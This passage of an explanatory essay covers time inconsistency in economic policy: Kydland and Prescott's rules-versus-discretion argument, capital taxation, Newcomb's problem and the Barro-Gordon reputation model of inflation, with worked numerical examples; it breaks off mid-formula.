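# Time Inconsistency and Policy Commitment: Rules, Discretion and Pledges to Pause AI

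## The problem, and the case for rules before 1977

In economic policy, time inconsistency arises when the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's aims and the facts have not changed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott brought the problem into macroeconomics, the study of inflation, employment and growth in whole economies, with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for that work.

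One of their examples is about flood control rather than money. A government would rather nobody lived on a certain flood plain, because protecting the land costs more than people would gain by living there instead of somewhere else. So it says that it will build no dams or levees. Families who believed this would settle elsewhere. But they can predict that once a town is there, flood control will be worth its cost and the government will want to provide it. So they build houses on the plain, and the army's engineers then build levees to protect them.

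Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 households would each gain $10,000 from a site by the river, that levees cost $3 million, and that without them floods would do $80,000 of damage to each house. Before anyone builds, the best choice is to leave the plain empty, because the households would gain only $1 million in total and the levees cost $3 million. Once all 100 have built, however, the government can prevent $8 million of damage by spending $3 million on levees, so it does. Taxpayers across the country share the bill, so each household keeps nearly all of its $10,000, while the country as a whole is $2 million worse off than if no one had built. On these figures the government would not build levees for a single house, so each household relies on others building too. Kydland and Prescott accordingly have their builder reason about what happens if "he and others" move in. A law against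 building on the plain would prevent the loss, but merely announcing that there will be no levees does not.

The constraints on the government change between the two dates in this story, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004). Before the houses are built, a policy on levees can influence where people live, but afterwards it can only affect whether they are protected from floods. The government's goals stay the same throughout and match those of its citizens. It also knows what levees cost and what damage floods do. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker of this kind takes the whole future into account at every step, and that the bad result is "not due to myopia".

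Economists had already studied plans that break down because tastes change, such as when a later generation ranks the outcomes differently from the generation that made the plan. In the flood plain example, nobody's tastes change. The government would still prefer that the houses were not there, even when it builds the levees.

### Rules, discretion and what people expect

A government with discretion over levees chooses in each period whatever is best given the situation then. A rule is a policy that the government fixes in advance, and it need not be rigid. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, retell the example with disaster relief in place of levees. One of their rules forbids relief. Another caps it at 10 per cent of the damaged property's value before the flood, so the government still responds to a flood, but on terms everybody knows beforehand.

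Most actual institutions fall somewhere between rules and discretion. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) describes a continuum for central banks, the public bodies that manage a country's money. A bank at one end has wide powers and an instruction to promote economic well-being, while a bank at the other end has only the task of buying government securities every week at a set pace.

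Commitment is an arrangement that prevents a government from later departing from an announced policy, or gives it something to lose if it does. One example is the constitutional amendment against flood relief that Buol and Vaughan suggest. Credibility is how far people expect the government to carry out the policy. A government can be credible without much commitment if people trust it for some other reason, but a bare promise is a poor way to gain credibility. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on the subject, a promise lacks credibility unless some mechanism gives the government something to lose by breaking it.

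The families by the river have rational expectations, meaning that they forecast policy from the government's known incentives and make no systematic error. This is a weaker assumption than perfect foresight. Kydland and Prescott need only a still weaker one, that people have some idea of how officials respond to events, for instance that tax rates fall in recessions and rise in booms. A planner steering a rocket can ignore expectations because the rocket, unlike households and firms, does not act on a forecast of the planner's next move.

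Kydland and Prescott acknowledged in 1977 that it was an open question whether real forecasts are rational. They mentioned one test, by Hirsch and Lovell, which measured expectations directly and found that the errors followed a pattern. They replied that the measurements may have been biased, and that in any case people would correct the error now that economists had published it. The second argument assumes that the public follows economic research, which is a strong assumption.

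### The Phillips curve and the natural rate of unemployment

Economists fought hardest over monetary policy, where the question was how inflation affects employment. In the late 1950s A. W. Phillips reported that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took this relation, known as the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

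Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, argued that the menu was an illusion, and Edmund Phelps came to the same view. Friedman said Phillips had failed to distinguish nominal wages, the sum in the pay packet, from real wages, what that sum will buy. Workers and employers care about real wages, so the nominal wages they agree to depend on the inflation they expect.

Friedman argues from an example in which prices have been stable and the central bank wants to push unemployment down to 3 per cent, below the rate the labour market would reach unaided. The bank speeds up the growth of money, so interest rates fall at first and spending rises. Because people have set wages and prices expecting prices to stay stable, most of the extra spending goes at first into output and jobs. Selling prices then begin to rise faster than wages. This makes labour cheaper for employers, while workers,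 who still judge their pay by the old prices, think they are earning more. Once workers notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, labour stops being cheap, and unemployment goes back up. To hold it at 3 per cent, the bank must surprise people again with still faster inflation.

Friedman called the level to which unemployment returns the natural rate. This rate can change, because it depends on minimum wages, trade unions, the cost of finding out about vacancies and much else that governments can alter. It does not depend on how fast prices rise, so long as people expect the rise. Friedman admitted that his evidence on timing was thin. He guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. He also pointed to Brazil, where the government had cut inflation from more than 75 per cent a year to about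 45. Even with inflation still that high, unemployment at first rose sharply, because people still expected something like the old inflation and wages, though rising more slowly than before, rose faster than prices.

Kydland and Prescott write the relation as a straight line:

u = u\* + λ(πᵉ − π)

Here u is unemployment, u\* the natural rate, π actual inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and λ (lambda) a positive number that measures how strongly unemployment responds to surprise inflation. With a natural rate of 5 per cent and a λ of one half, unemployment falls to 4 per cent if people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 4. If they expect 4 per cent and get 4, unemployment stays at 5 per cent, and the country has extra inflation with no gain in jobs.

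### Simons, Friedman and the distrust of officials

Economists wanted to bind central banks with rules long before 1977. Fischer finds the dispute between rules and discretion in Britain in the years before the Bank Charter Act of 1844, when the Currency School wanted the supply of banknotes to follow the country's gold and the Banking School preferred to rely on bankers' judgment. Dellas and Tavlas (2021) argue in *On the Evolution of the Rules versus Discretion Debate* that this is a misreading, because both schools accepted a single rule, the gold standard, and disagreed only about how actively to manage money under it. They date the real dispute to Chicago in the 1930s. In the 1920s, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had tried to restore the gold standard abroad, prevent inflation, smooth the business cycle and cool the stock market, and those goals conflicted.

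In *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936), the Chicago economist Henry Simons concluded that no body of officials should have such latitude over money. He accepted discretion in some fields, such as public health, where authorities cannot work from a list of legislative prescriptions. But firms sign contracts in money, he argued, and under an unpredictable central bank "every business venture becomes largely a speculation on the future of monetary policy". He also objected on democratic grounds that legislatures were handing their own powers to experts.

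Simons was less sure which rule to have. He admired a rule fixing the total quantity of money, which a legislature could enact in a sentence and which would take almost no judgement to run. But he declined to recommend it for the time being, because people can hoard money or spend it faster, and the amount held in savings accounts and other near-substitutes can change while the official quantity stays fixed. As an interim measure he favoured stabilising a price index. He complained that this sets a goal but leaves administrators to decide how to reach it, though he thought it "infinitely better than no system at all". His complaint was fair because, as Dwyer points out in *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy*, a central bank told to keep prices level must still forecast how much money people will want to hold, and that almost inevitably takes judgement.

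Milton Friedman wanted a rule that required less forecasting, under which the central bank would make the money stock grow at a steady, published rate and do nothing else. Dellas and Tavlas (2016) record that he proposed the idea to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in 1958. Ten years later he was recommending 3 to 5 per cent a year for currency plus commercial bank deposits, though he cared more about keeping the rate steady than about choosing the right one.

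His main reason was that policymakers know too little about when their actions will take effect. A change in monetary policy affects the economy six, nine, twelve or fifteen months later, and nobody can say in advance which. Officials who judge by current conditions see no response to what they have just done, so they do more of it. By his account, the Federal Reserve was right to tighten in early 1966 but was at least a year late, and it then tightened so much that it produced the sharpest change in money growth since the war. At the end of the year it reversed course and eased too much. The worst case was the slump of 1929 to 1933, when the Federal Reserve forced or permitted a one-third fall in the American money stock that it had the power to prevent.

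The other reason was distrust. Dellas and Tavlas quote Friedman's complaint, in his 1960 book, that discretion lets policy shift with the people in charge, exposes them to political pressure, and leaves the public no standard for judging them. His older colleague Lloyd Mints had been careful to say that he was not attacking individuals, and he thought another group of men with the same powers would have done no better.

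### Why discretion seemed to win

Fischer reviewed this case in 1988 and found it mostly unconvincing. He accepted that shielding a central bank from politicians is worthwhile, but noted that it fits badly with a general preference for democratic decisions. He rejected the argument that a money rule makes officials easier to judge, because meeting the rule may be irrelevant to prices and employment. He also dismissed the benefit of certainty about the money stock, since people want certainty about prices and output instead. He argued that long lags do not rule out an active policy if officials know how long they are, and that uncertain lags are a reason to act gently rather than not at all. Finally, the speed at which money circulates had changed a good deal, in partly predictable ways, so a central bank tied to constant money growth would have to ignore information it had.

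A logical objection to rules lay behind these particular complaints. Suppose that 4 per cent money growth is the best policy. A central bank with discretion can choose 4 per cent every year, just as a bound one would, and can still switch to 5 if the banking system changes. Until 1977, in Fischer's account, discretion therefore appeared to dominate rules, because officials could follow any good rule without being bound by it. The view was common. Dwyer quotes Stephen Turnovsky, who wrote in the same year as Kydland and Prescott that "a judiciously chosen discretionary policy will always be superior" to holding the instrument constant, with one exception.

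The logical objection to rules assumes that officials will use discretion judiciously. Simons and Friedman doubted that they would, and the objection does not answer that doubt. But it does reduce the case for rules to a claim about the quality of officials and their forecasts, which weakens as either improves. Friedman seems to have noticed this problem. In 1962 he compared a monetary rule with the Bill of Rights, which protects speakers whom the public might well silence if it voted on them one at a time. In 1972 he suggested that a policy steadies private expectations more when a rule requires it than when officials merely happen to follow it. Fischer remarks that the basis for this second argument was not clear.

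A stronger argument for rules would have to show that even officials who understand the economy, want what the public wants and look ahead do worse with discretion than under a rule. It would therefore have to find something that a rule achieves and discretion cannot. The flood plain example suggests where to look. A government with discretion can refuse to build levees, as a government under a rule can, but it cannot make families expect the refusal, and they choose where to live before it acts. In monetary policy, the workers and firms who set wages and prices in advance would be in the families' position, since they rely on a forecast of what a central bank with known incentives will do next.

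## 1977 to 1980: why the best plan stops being the best choice

The proof that Kydland and Prescott published in 1977 applies to any policy that people try to forecast. They had set out to show that standard planning methods still work when expectations are rational. They noticed early on that these methods did not give the best results, but thought the problem was minor. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims led them to what a footnote describes as the paper's "radical conclusions".

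### The two-period proof

The proof starts from a list of government policies, one for each period, and a matching list of private decisions, such as how much to save or where to build. Everyone agrees on one measure of social welfare, S, which depends on both lists. The optimal policy is the list a government would pick if it could fix every entry at the start. A policy is consistent if the government's choice in each period makes S as high as possible, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that it will choose later policies in the same way. A government with discretion will therefore carry out a consistent policy, which usually leaves people worse off than the optimal one.

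Two periods are enough to show why. Let p₁ and p₂ be the policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ the private decisions:

x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂)

The later policy, p₂, helps determine the earlier decision, x₁, because people act on their forecast of p₂. With rational expectations and no uncertainty, that forecast is correct.

When period 2 arrives, x₁ is in the past. A small change in p₂ can then affect welfare directly, or by changing x₂. The government has done the best it can when these two effects add up to zero:

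(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0

Each fraction measures how much the upper quantity changes when the lower one rises slightly. A government that could fix p₂ at the outset would use a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the product of ∂X₁/∂p₂ and the square bracket. ∂X₁/∂p₂ is the response of early private decisions to the policy people expect, and the bracket is the value to society of a change in those decisions, including any effect on x₂. Under discretion, the government ignores this term because nothing it does in period 2 can change x₁. In the flood plain example, the missing term is the benefit of families staying away because they expect no levees.

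The two conditions agree only when the extra term is zero, which can happen in two ways. Expected policy may have no influence on early decisions, for example if families chose their sites without thinking about floods. Or a small change in those decisions may make society no better or worse off, for example if families had to pay for the levees themselves and so had already weighed the full cost of living there.

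### Patents and the tax on capital

Patents raise the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spends $50 million developing a pill that costs $1 to make, and that a patent lets it charge $5. Once the pill exists, cancelling the patent would bring the price down towards $1, and patients who can afford $2 but not $5 would get the medicine. Cancellation would not undo the research, because the firm has already paid for it. Cancelling the patent is therefore the efficient policy at that point, but if firms expected the government to do this, they would soon develop few new pills.

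In their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone would seriously propose removing patent protection from inventions that already exist. Economists instead compare rules, asking how long a patent should last given the reward for invention and the cost of monopoly. The paper uses patents and flood control as examples because people already see that deciding such cases afresh each time is foolish. For inflation and unemployment, however, the usual advice was to do whatever was best in the current situation.

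Taxes on capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets, create a similar temptation. *Dynamic inconsistency, co-operation and the benevolent dissembling government* (Fischer, working paper 1979, published 1980) analysed a government that can tax both capital and labour. Suppose such a government needs revenue of 60, and the courts let it take at most 60 per cent of anyone's capital. The numbers here and below are invented.

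If a government needs to raise 60 and people expect a capital tax of 20 per cent, they invest 100. The capital tax raises 20, and a wage tax raises the other 40. But once the capital exists, a 60 per cent capital tax would raise the full 60, and the government could abolish the wage tax. It would want to do this for its citizens' sake, because the wage tax discourages work. If people foresee the 60 per cent tax, however, they invest only 30. The capital tax then raises 18, less than it did at the lower rate, and the wage tax must raise 42. Going back to 20 per cent at that stage would not help, because it would raise only 6.

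Under an old principle of public finance, governments should tax most heavily whatever responds least to the tax. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the scientific background to their Nobel Prize, shows that the best tax on capital under this principle changes once people have invested. Before they invest, capital responds to the expected tax, so the government should tax it with restraint. Afterwards capital cannot respond, so the government should tax it before taxing wages. In the Academy's version, the law sets no limit on the capital tax, and the government needs more revenue than capital can supply. It therefore taxes capital at 100 per cent. Because people expect this, they save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

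UC Davis' *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of lecture notes on Fischer's paper, explains how to solve such a model backwards. The first step is to find the taxes the government would choose in period 2 for any given amount of capital. In Fischer's model, the government sets the labour tax at zero and raises its revenue from capital. The next step is to find how much people would invest for any tax they might expect, and the last is to find the tax rate at which the tax people expect is the one the government chooses.

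Kydland and Prescott suspected that something like this was happening in the oil industry of the 1970s. Some politicians wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued correctly that the tax could not affect investments already made. But companies that expect such taxes, or price controls, will explore less. Kydland and Prescott offered no data on this. They also suggested that workers who controlled a government might rationally want a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because this protection would encourage saving, which would increase capital and raise wages.

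### Why identical households still lose

The bad outcome does not require conflict between workers and capitalists. Stokey (2003), looking back at the 1977 paper in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that it can occur in a society of identical households whose government wants only to make the typical household as well off as possible. Two conditions are enough to produce it: people's present choices depend on the policy they anticipate, and those choices help or harm others in a way the chooser does not take into account (an external effect). These conditions match the two parts of the term that discretion drops, which are the response of early decisions to expected policy and the value to society of changing those decisions.

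In the invented economy, the external effect is tax revenue. Suppose there are a million households, and one of them invests 1 more under a 60 per cent tax. It pays 0.6 more in tax, which slightly lowers the taxes of all million households. The household bears the whole cost but gets only a millionth of the benefit, so it invests less than the households would collectively want.

This is also why a benevolent government would like to deceive people. If it could announce 20 per cent, collect 60 and abolish the wage tax, every household would be better off than if it had actually collected 20. Hence the "benevolent dissembling government" in Fischer's title. As Stokey says, everyone would gain if everyone could be fooled, but rational households cannot be. She adds that the households' interests are less aligned than they seem. Although identical, they are not a "team", because each wants the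 benefit for itself and would rather its neighbours supplied the revenue.

Kydland and Prescott (1980) made nearly the same concession in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations and the Feasibility and Desirability of Stabilization*. They wrote that the best tax policy is almost surely time inconsistent, and that no conflict between social and private aims causes this, except that people value public goods and prefer not to pay taxes. That exception is large, because it makes the households different from a team.

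Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, examined when the problem goes away in a broad class of models with one representative consumer, one representative firm and perfect foresight. Consistency holds if private choices depend only on present conditions and how fast these are changing. It also holds if the consumer takes into account every limit on the government that the consumer's own choices affect, as a team would. Tesfatsion considers both requirements stringent. Fischer had found that consistency returns in his model when the government uses only taxes that do not distort behaviour, such as a fixed sum per head. In Tesfatsion's wider class of models, such taxes are neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency.

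### Money and public debt

The argument about capital carries over to money. *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy* (Calvo, 1978) showed that the best monetary policy must be time inconsistent if all taxes distort behaviour and people have perfect foresight. Kydland and Prescott suggest thinking of inflation as a tax on liquidity, that is, on holding wealth in a form that can be spent at once. People who expect high inflation keep little cash, which is inconvenient. Once they hold cash, though, an unexpected jump in prices reduces its value, and the government that issued it gains without having to raise other taxes.

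Calvo's government wants revenue, whereas the policymaker in the 1977 paper's inflation example wants to reduce unemployment. The temptation to surprise people with inflation therefore does not depend on the Phillips curve. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Auernheimer had pointed out the revenue motive in 1974, and Calvo examined it more closely but did not work out what happens when a government has discretion.

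Public debt gives a government another reason to abandon a plan, but it may also supply a remedy. In 1983 Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey analysed a government that inherits both debts and a schedule of future taxes. Changing the taxes alters how much people work and save, which moves interest rates and the value of outstanding bonds. A new government may therefore gain by shifting taxes between years to reduce the value of its debts. Lucas and Stokey's solution was for a government to choose when its debt falls due so that its successor would gain nothing by changing the tax schedule.

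In *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, Persson, Persson and Svensson (1987) extended the idea to Calvo's problem by using two kinds of bond, nominal ones that promise a fixed sum and indexed ones that rise with prices. In an invented and much simplified example, a government has issued 100 in cash but is owed 100 in fixed sums. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of both by the same amount, so the government gains nothing. In a later paper subtitled *A Solution*, Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006) showed that the method works for quite general policies, including ones with positive inflation.

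Under this form of commitment, each government keeps its discretion and still chooses to carry out the plan. But it would be difficult for a finance ministry to implement, because the ministry would have to correctly calculate the particular maturity structure that the 2006 result requires and pass it on to its successor. It also relies on the successor paying its debts, and Stokey lists default on debt among the settings where time inconsistency arises.

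### Control theory and the investment tax credit

In the 1970s many economists hoped to manage the economy with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by choosing the best setting for its current state at each moment. Kydland and Prescott concluded that economists could never use it to plan an economy in which people have rational expectations, and they supported this with a computed example.

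The example is an investment tax credit, which reduces a firm's tax bill by a certain amount for each unit it invests. In the model, firms plan new capacity in one period, spread the spending over that period and the next, and cannot use the capacity until the period after that. How much they invest in one period therefore depends on the credit they expect in the next. The government varies the credit to keep output and investment close to its targets.

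In Kydland and Prescott's example, the government has never varied the investment tax credit, and statisticians have estimated how firms invest under that policy. The government then uses control theory to find the best rule for varying the credit, wrongly assuming that firms will behave as before. Firms adapt to the new rule, the statisticians announce that the structure of the economy has changed, and the government calculates another rule. Kydland and Prescott thought real policymakers were doing essentially this. Lucas had made a related criticism in 1976, arguing that estimates of private behaviour under one policy are a poor guide to behaviour under another.

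In most runs the process eventually settled. In one of these, the economy improved over the first two rounds but began to do worse after the third. It ended up much worse off than if the government had left the credit alone, by a margin roughly equal to having every variable 10 per cent off target. In another run the process never settled, and each new rule produced larger swings.

The runs that settled are stronger evidence than the run with growing swings, because the latter assumed that strong demand in one period tends to be followed by weak demand in the next. By the end of a run that settled, firms behave just as the government's estimates predict, so the government is no longer making a forecasting mistake. It has reached the consistent policy, the one that is best in each period given that everyone expects the same rule to continue. Even so, in every such case Kydland and Prescott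 found another simple rule that did better, usually by a substantial amount. They described their models as "far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations".

Kydland and Prescott's 1977 criticism of control theory was too sweeping. Yuan, Miller and Chen (2006), in *The Making of Optimal and Consistent Policy*, point out that control theory can still identify the optimal plan, which serves as a benchmark for designing institutions. They quote a later paper in which Kydland and Prescott say much the same. The 1977 criticism does hold against solving the problem again each period, because once people have acted on an optimal plan, the rest of it is no longer optimal. Predicting what a government with discretion will do requires game theory, which treats today's government, later governments and the public as separate players.

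Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare policy rules and recommend one that works well in practice. They preferred simple rules, so everyone could see when a policymaker broke one. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years, a delay that would leave almost no room for discretion. They thought constant money growth and constant tax rates were the safer course until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle.

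### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

In all these models, the public predicts what the government will do, and then the government chooses. A well-known puzzle in philosophy, devised by William Newcomb in 1960 and published by Robert Nozick in 1969, has the same form. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the box empty.

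Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, applied Newcomb's problem to economic policy. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations a "perfect example" of a practical Newcomb problem. In Broome's case, a government must decide whether to expand the money supply. It most prefers an unexpected expansion, which raises employment. Its second choice is no expansion when nobody expects one, and its third is an expected expansion, which only causes inflation. The worst outcome is no expansion when people expect one, because that causes a recession.

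The invented capital tax fits the same pattern. The table gives the player's winnings and the revenue from the tax:

| | One box | Both boxes | Tax of 20% | Tax of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor or public expects restraint | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Predictor or public expects no restraint | $0 | $1,000 | 6 | 18 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more than taking one, whatever the predictor foresaw. But a player who takes one box, as predicted, leaves with $1 million, while a player who takes both, as predicted, leaves with $1,000. The tax example has the same structure. A 60 per cent tax raises more than a 20 per cent tax, whatever the public expected, but the government collects 20 if the public correctly expects the lower rate and only 18 if it correctly expects the higher one.

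*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the puzzle needs no new decision theory because the right choice depends on when the player chooses. Before the prediction, the player would want to commit to taking one box, but afterwards the same player would want both. This argument will not persuade philosophers who think that taking one box is right even after the prediction. Kydland and Prescott ruled out that view by definition, without refuting it, because under a consistent policy as they define it, the government takes earlier private decisions as given.

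Newcomb's problem differs from the tax case in what the chooser can see. People who favour one box often reason that taking it is strong evidence that the million is inside. A finance minister can count the machines before setting the tax, so the choice of rate is no further evidence of how much people have invested. Newcomb's predictor also foresees what this particular player will do, however unusual the player's resolve, whereas the public reasons from the government's known incentives. A government secretly determined to stick to 20 per cent would therefore still find only 30 of capital to tax.

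Governments also set taxes year after year, while Newcomb's player chooses once. McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, argues that a policymaker can therefore escape the problem without legal constraint, by acting as if bound by a rule until people expect it. McCallum thinks those who say such a rule could never be credible are assuming that expectations must be correct from the first day of a new policy. That criticism is fair, but it does not explain why a government would keep following the rule. In the invented economy, the government would collect 6 a year instead of 18 while people doubted it. Once people believed it, the government would have to turn down 60 and accept 20 every year.

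## 1983 to 1990: the inflation model and the power of reputation

A government that keeps a rule gives up the gain from breaking it every year, so it needs a reason to continue. In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon suggested that reputation could be that reason. A government that breaks its word gains once, but people then expect it to do so again, which leaves it worse off in the following years. Barro and Gordon developed this argument for inflation, starting from an example in the 1977 paper.

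### Inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott drew their example as a graph of the Phillips curve. If people expect no inflation, the government prefers a point on the curve with some inflation and unemployment below the natural rate, so the forecast of zero is wrong. A forecast comes true only if it is so high that the government no longer thinks a surprise is worth the extra inflation. Unemployment is then back at the natural rate but inflation is higher, and economists call the excess the inflation bias.

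In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) explain why a government that shares the public's aims would want unemployment below the natural rate. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, and someone deciding whether to take a job ignores the tax revenue it would bring to everybody else. The natural rate is therefore higher than people would collectively choose. A government that could remove this distortion would have no reason to create surprise inflation, but Barro and Gordon assume that it must fund its spending with distorting taxes. In their model, a higher natural rate brings a larger inflation bias.

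For their work on reputation, Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, used a simpler formula for the cost to society in each period:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here z is the cost, π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much each point of surprise inflation helps. Because the formula squares inflation, 4 per cent inflation does four times as much harm as 2 per cent. Barro and Gordon admitted that economists did not have a very convincing explanation of why inflation is so costly.

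Surprise inflation may benefit a government by creating extra jobs or by raising revenue. The American government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation reduced the real value of its debt by about $10 billion. It raised about $8 billion that year by creating money.

A central bank with discretion chooses π after people have settled on πᵉ. Raising inflation slightly adds aπ to the cost for each extra point and takes away b. The bank therefore raises inflation until aπ equals b, which gives

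π = b/a

Expected inflation does not appear in this result, so the bank chooses b/a whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect b/a. The inflation then surprises nobody and brings no benefit, leaving a loss of b²/(2a).

With a = 1 and b = 6, inflation under discretion is 6 per cent. The table gives the cost in each case, and a negative cost is a gain.

| | People expect | Bank delivers | Cost |
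|---|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps a zero-inflation rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Bank cheats on the rule | 0% | 6% | −18 |
| Discretion | 6% | 6% | 18 |
| Bank delivers zero but nobody believed it would | 6% | 0% | 36 |

When the bank cheats, inflation does harm of 18, but six points of surprise inflation bring a benefit of 36. Under discretion the harm is still 18, but there is no surprise to offset it, so employment is the same as under the rule. The last row shows why a distrusted bank cannot simply switch to stable prices. Wages have already risen in anticipation of 6 per cent inflation, so zero inflation causes a recession and does twice as much harm as the inflation people expected.

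### The temptation to cheat and the loss of trust

Barro and Gordon then supposed that the bank and the public face each other repeatedly, with no final period. If the bank did what people expected last period, they trust it to follow its announced rule this period. If it surprised them, they expect 6 per cent inflation for one period and then trust it again. The bank weighs future costs by a discount factor, q, between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, a cost of 10 next period counts as 5 today.

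Under these assumptions the bank will not keep a rule of zero inflation. Cheating gains it 18 now and raises its loss next period from 0 to 18. That later loss counts for only 18q today, which is less than 18 because q is below 1. People can work this out too, so they never expect zero inflation.

A rule of 2 per cent is easier to keep. If the bank cheats by raising inflation from 2 to 6 per cent, the harm from inflation rises from 2 to 18, but the four points of surprise are worth 24, so the net gain is 8. In the next period the harm is 18 instead of 2, a loss of 16, which counts as 8 today if q is 0.5. The gain and the loss are equal, so 2 per cent is the lowest rule this bank can be trusted to keep.

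For a rule that sets inflation at any level π up to b/a, the two sides of the comparison are:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

loss of trust = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

The square bracket equals (b/a − π)(b/a + π), so for any rule below b/a both sides contain the factor (a/2)(b/a − π). Cancelling it shows that the bank keeps the rule if b/a − π is no greater than q(b/a + π). The lowest inflation that reputation can sustain is therefore

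π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q = 0.5, this gives inflation of 2 per cent, as before. With q = 0.8, it gives about 0.67 per cent. The loss per period is 2 at the lower q and about 0.2 at the higher, compared with 18 under discretion, so even a rather impatient bank avoids most of the loss. A bank that gives no weight to the future has a q of zero, and inflation returns to 6 per cent. Barro and Gordon expected governments to discount the future more heavily in wartime, and gave this as one reason why wars bring inflation.

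These figures depend on people forgiving the bank after one period. If they withheld trust for two periods, a bank with q = 0.8 would lose 18 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 26, by cheating on a zero-inflation rule, so it would keep the rule. If trust never returned, any bank with q of at least 0.5 would keep it. Harsher punishment always looks better in this model because nobody has to carry it out. Barro and Gordon compared the limiting case to capital punishment.

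The comparison changes when inflation depends partly on luck, because people may then stop trusting a bank that kept its word. Stokey uses this to explain why a bank might fix its exchange rate even if controlling the growth of money would keep inflation steadier. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, but in Stokey's model people cannot see money growth and must judge the bank by the inflation that follows, so they sometimes punish it by mistake.

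Barro and Gordon also let the value of a surprise vary. Suppose b is 3 in quiet years and 9 in emergencies, each equally likely, and people form expectations before they know which kind of year is coming. The best rule is then 3 per cent inflation in emergencies and prices falling by 3 per cent in quiet years, so that people expect zero on average. This rule yields a gain of 22.5 in an emergency and a loss of 13.5 in a quiet year, which is better on average than zero inflation every year. But in a quiet year the bank would prefer to keep prices steady and avoid a recession. If it did, people would expect 1.5 per cent inflation, and the surprise in an emergency would be smaller. Barro and Gordon described the recession as an investment in credibility. But one period of lost trust is not enough to enforce this rule either.

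All of this assumes that people use a bank's past conduct to predict its future conduct. In *Comments on the Barro and Gordon paper*, which appeared alongside the article, the economist John Taylor pointed out that if a committee sets policy and its members change every period, people may not be able to predict what one committee will do from what the last one did.

### When everyone knows the last period

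Reputation also fails in this model if everyone knows when the game will end. Suppose the bank will set policy for exactly ten periods. In the tenth, it has no future trust to lose, so it chooses 6 per cent inflation, and people expect that. The penalty for cheating in the ninth would be that people expect 6 per cent in the tenth, but they expect that anyway, so the bank chooses 6 per cent in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the bank chooses 6 per cent in all ten.

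An uncertain ending does much less damage. Barro and Gordon treat the chance that the game will stop as a further reason to discount the future. If q is 0.8 and the game has a one in four chance of ending each period, the bank behaves as if q were 0.6. The lowest inflation it can sustain rises from 0.67 to 1.5 per cent.

A known end date seems unlikely to ruin trust decades beforehand. In 1982 two pairs of game theorists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied a similar puzzle about firms that fight off new rivals to look tough. They assumed that a rival cannot be sure what kind of firm it faces. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, applied this idea to monetary policy, and Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, developed a version using the cost formula above.

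### Committed and uncommitted policymakers

In Barro's version, a policymaker serves a fixed term of publicly known length. A committed policymaker can bind himself to zero inflation and always delivers it. An uncommitted one has the same aims but cannot bind himself, so at each date he does whatever looks best from then on. People cannot see which kind they have, so they start with an estimate of the probability that he is committed and revise it as they watch what he does.

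The uncommitted policymaker can therefore gain by imitating the committed one. Once he chooses 6 per cent inflation, people know he is uncommitted and expect 6 per cent for the rest of his term. If he waits, he can still surprise them later. In his final year he gains nothing by waiting, so he chooses 6 per cent.

Shortly before the end, his behaviour has to be unpredictable. If people were sure that he would cheat in year 17 of a 20-year term, then zero inflation in that year would convince them that he was committed. They would expect zero the next year, and he would do better to wait and cheat then. In equilibrium he in effect tosses a weighted coin. If α is the public's estimate that he is committed, and p is the chance that an uncommitted policymaker delivers zero inflation this year, then after a year of zero inflation the estimate becomes

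α/[α + (1 − α)p]

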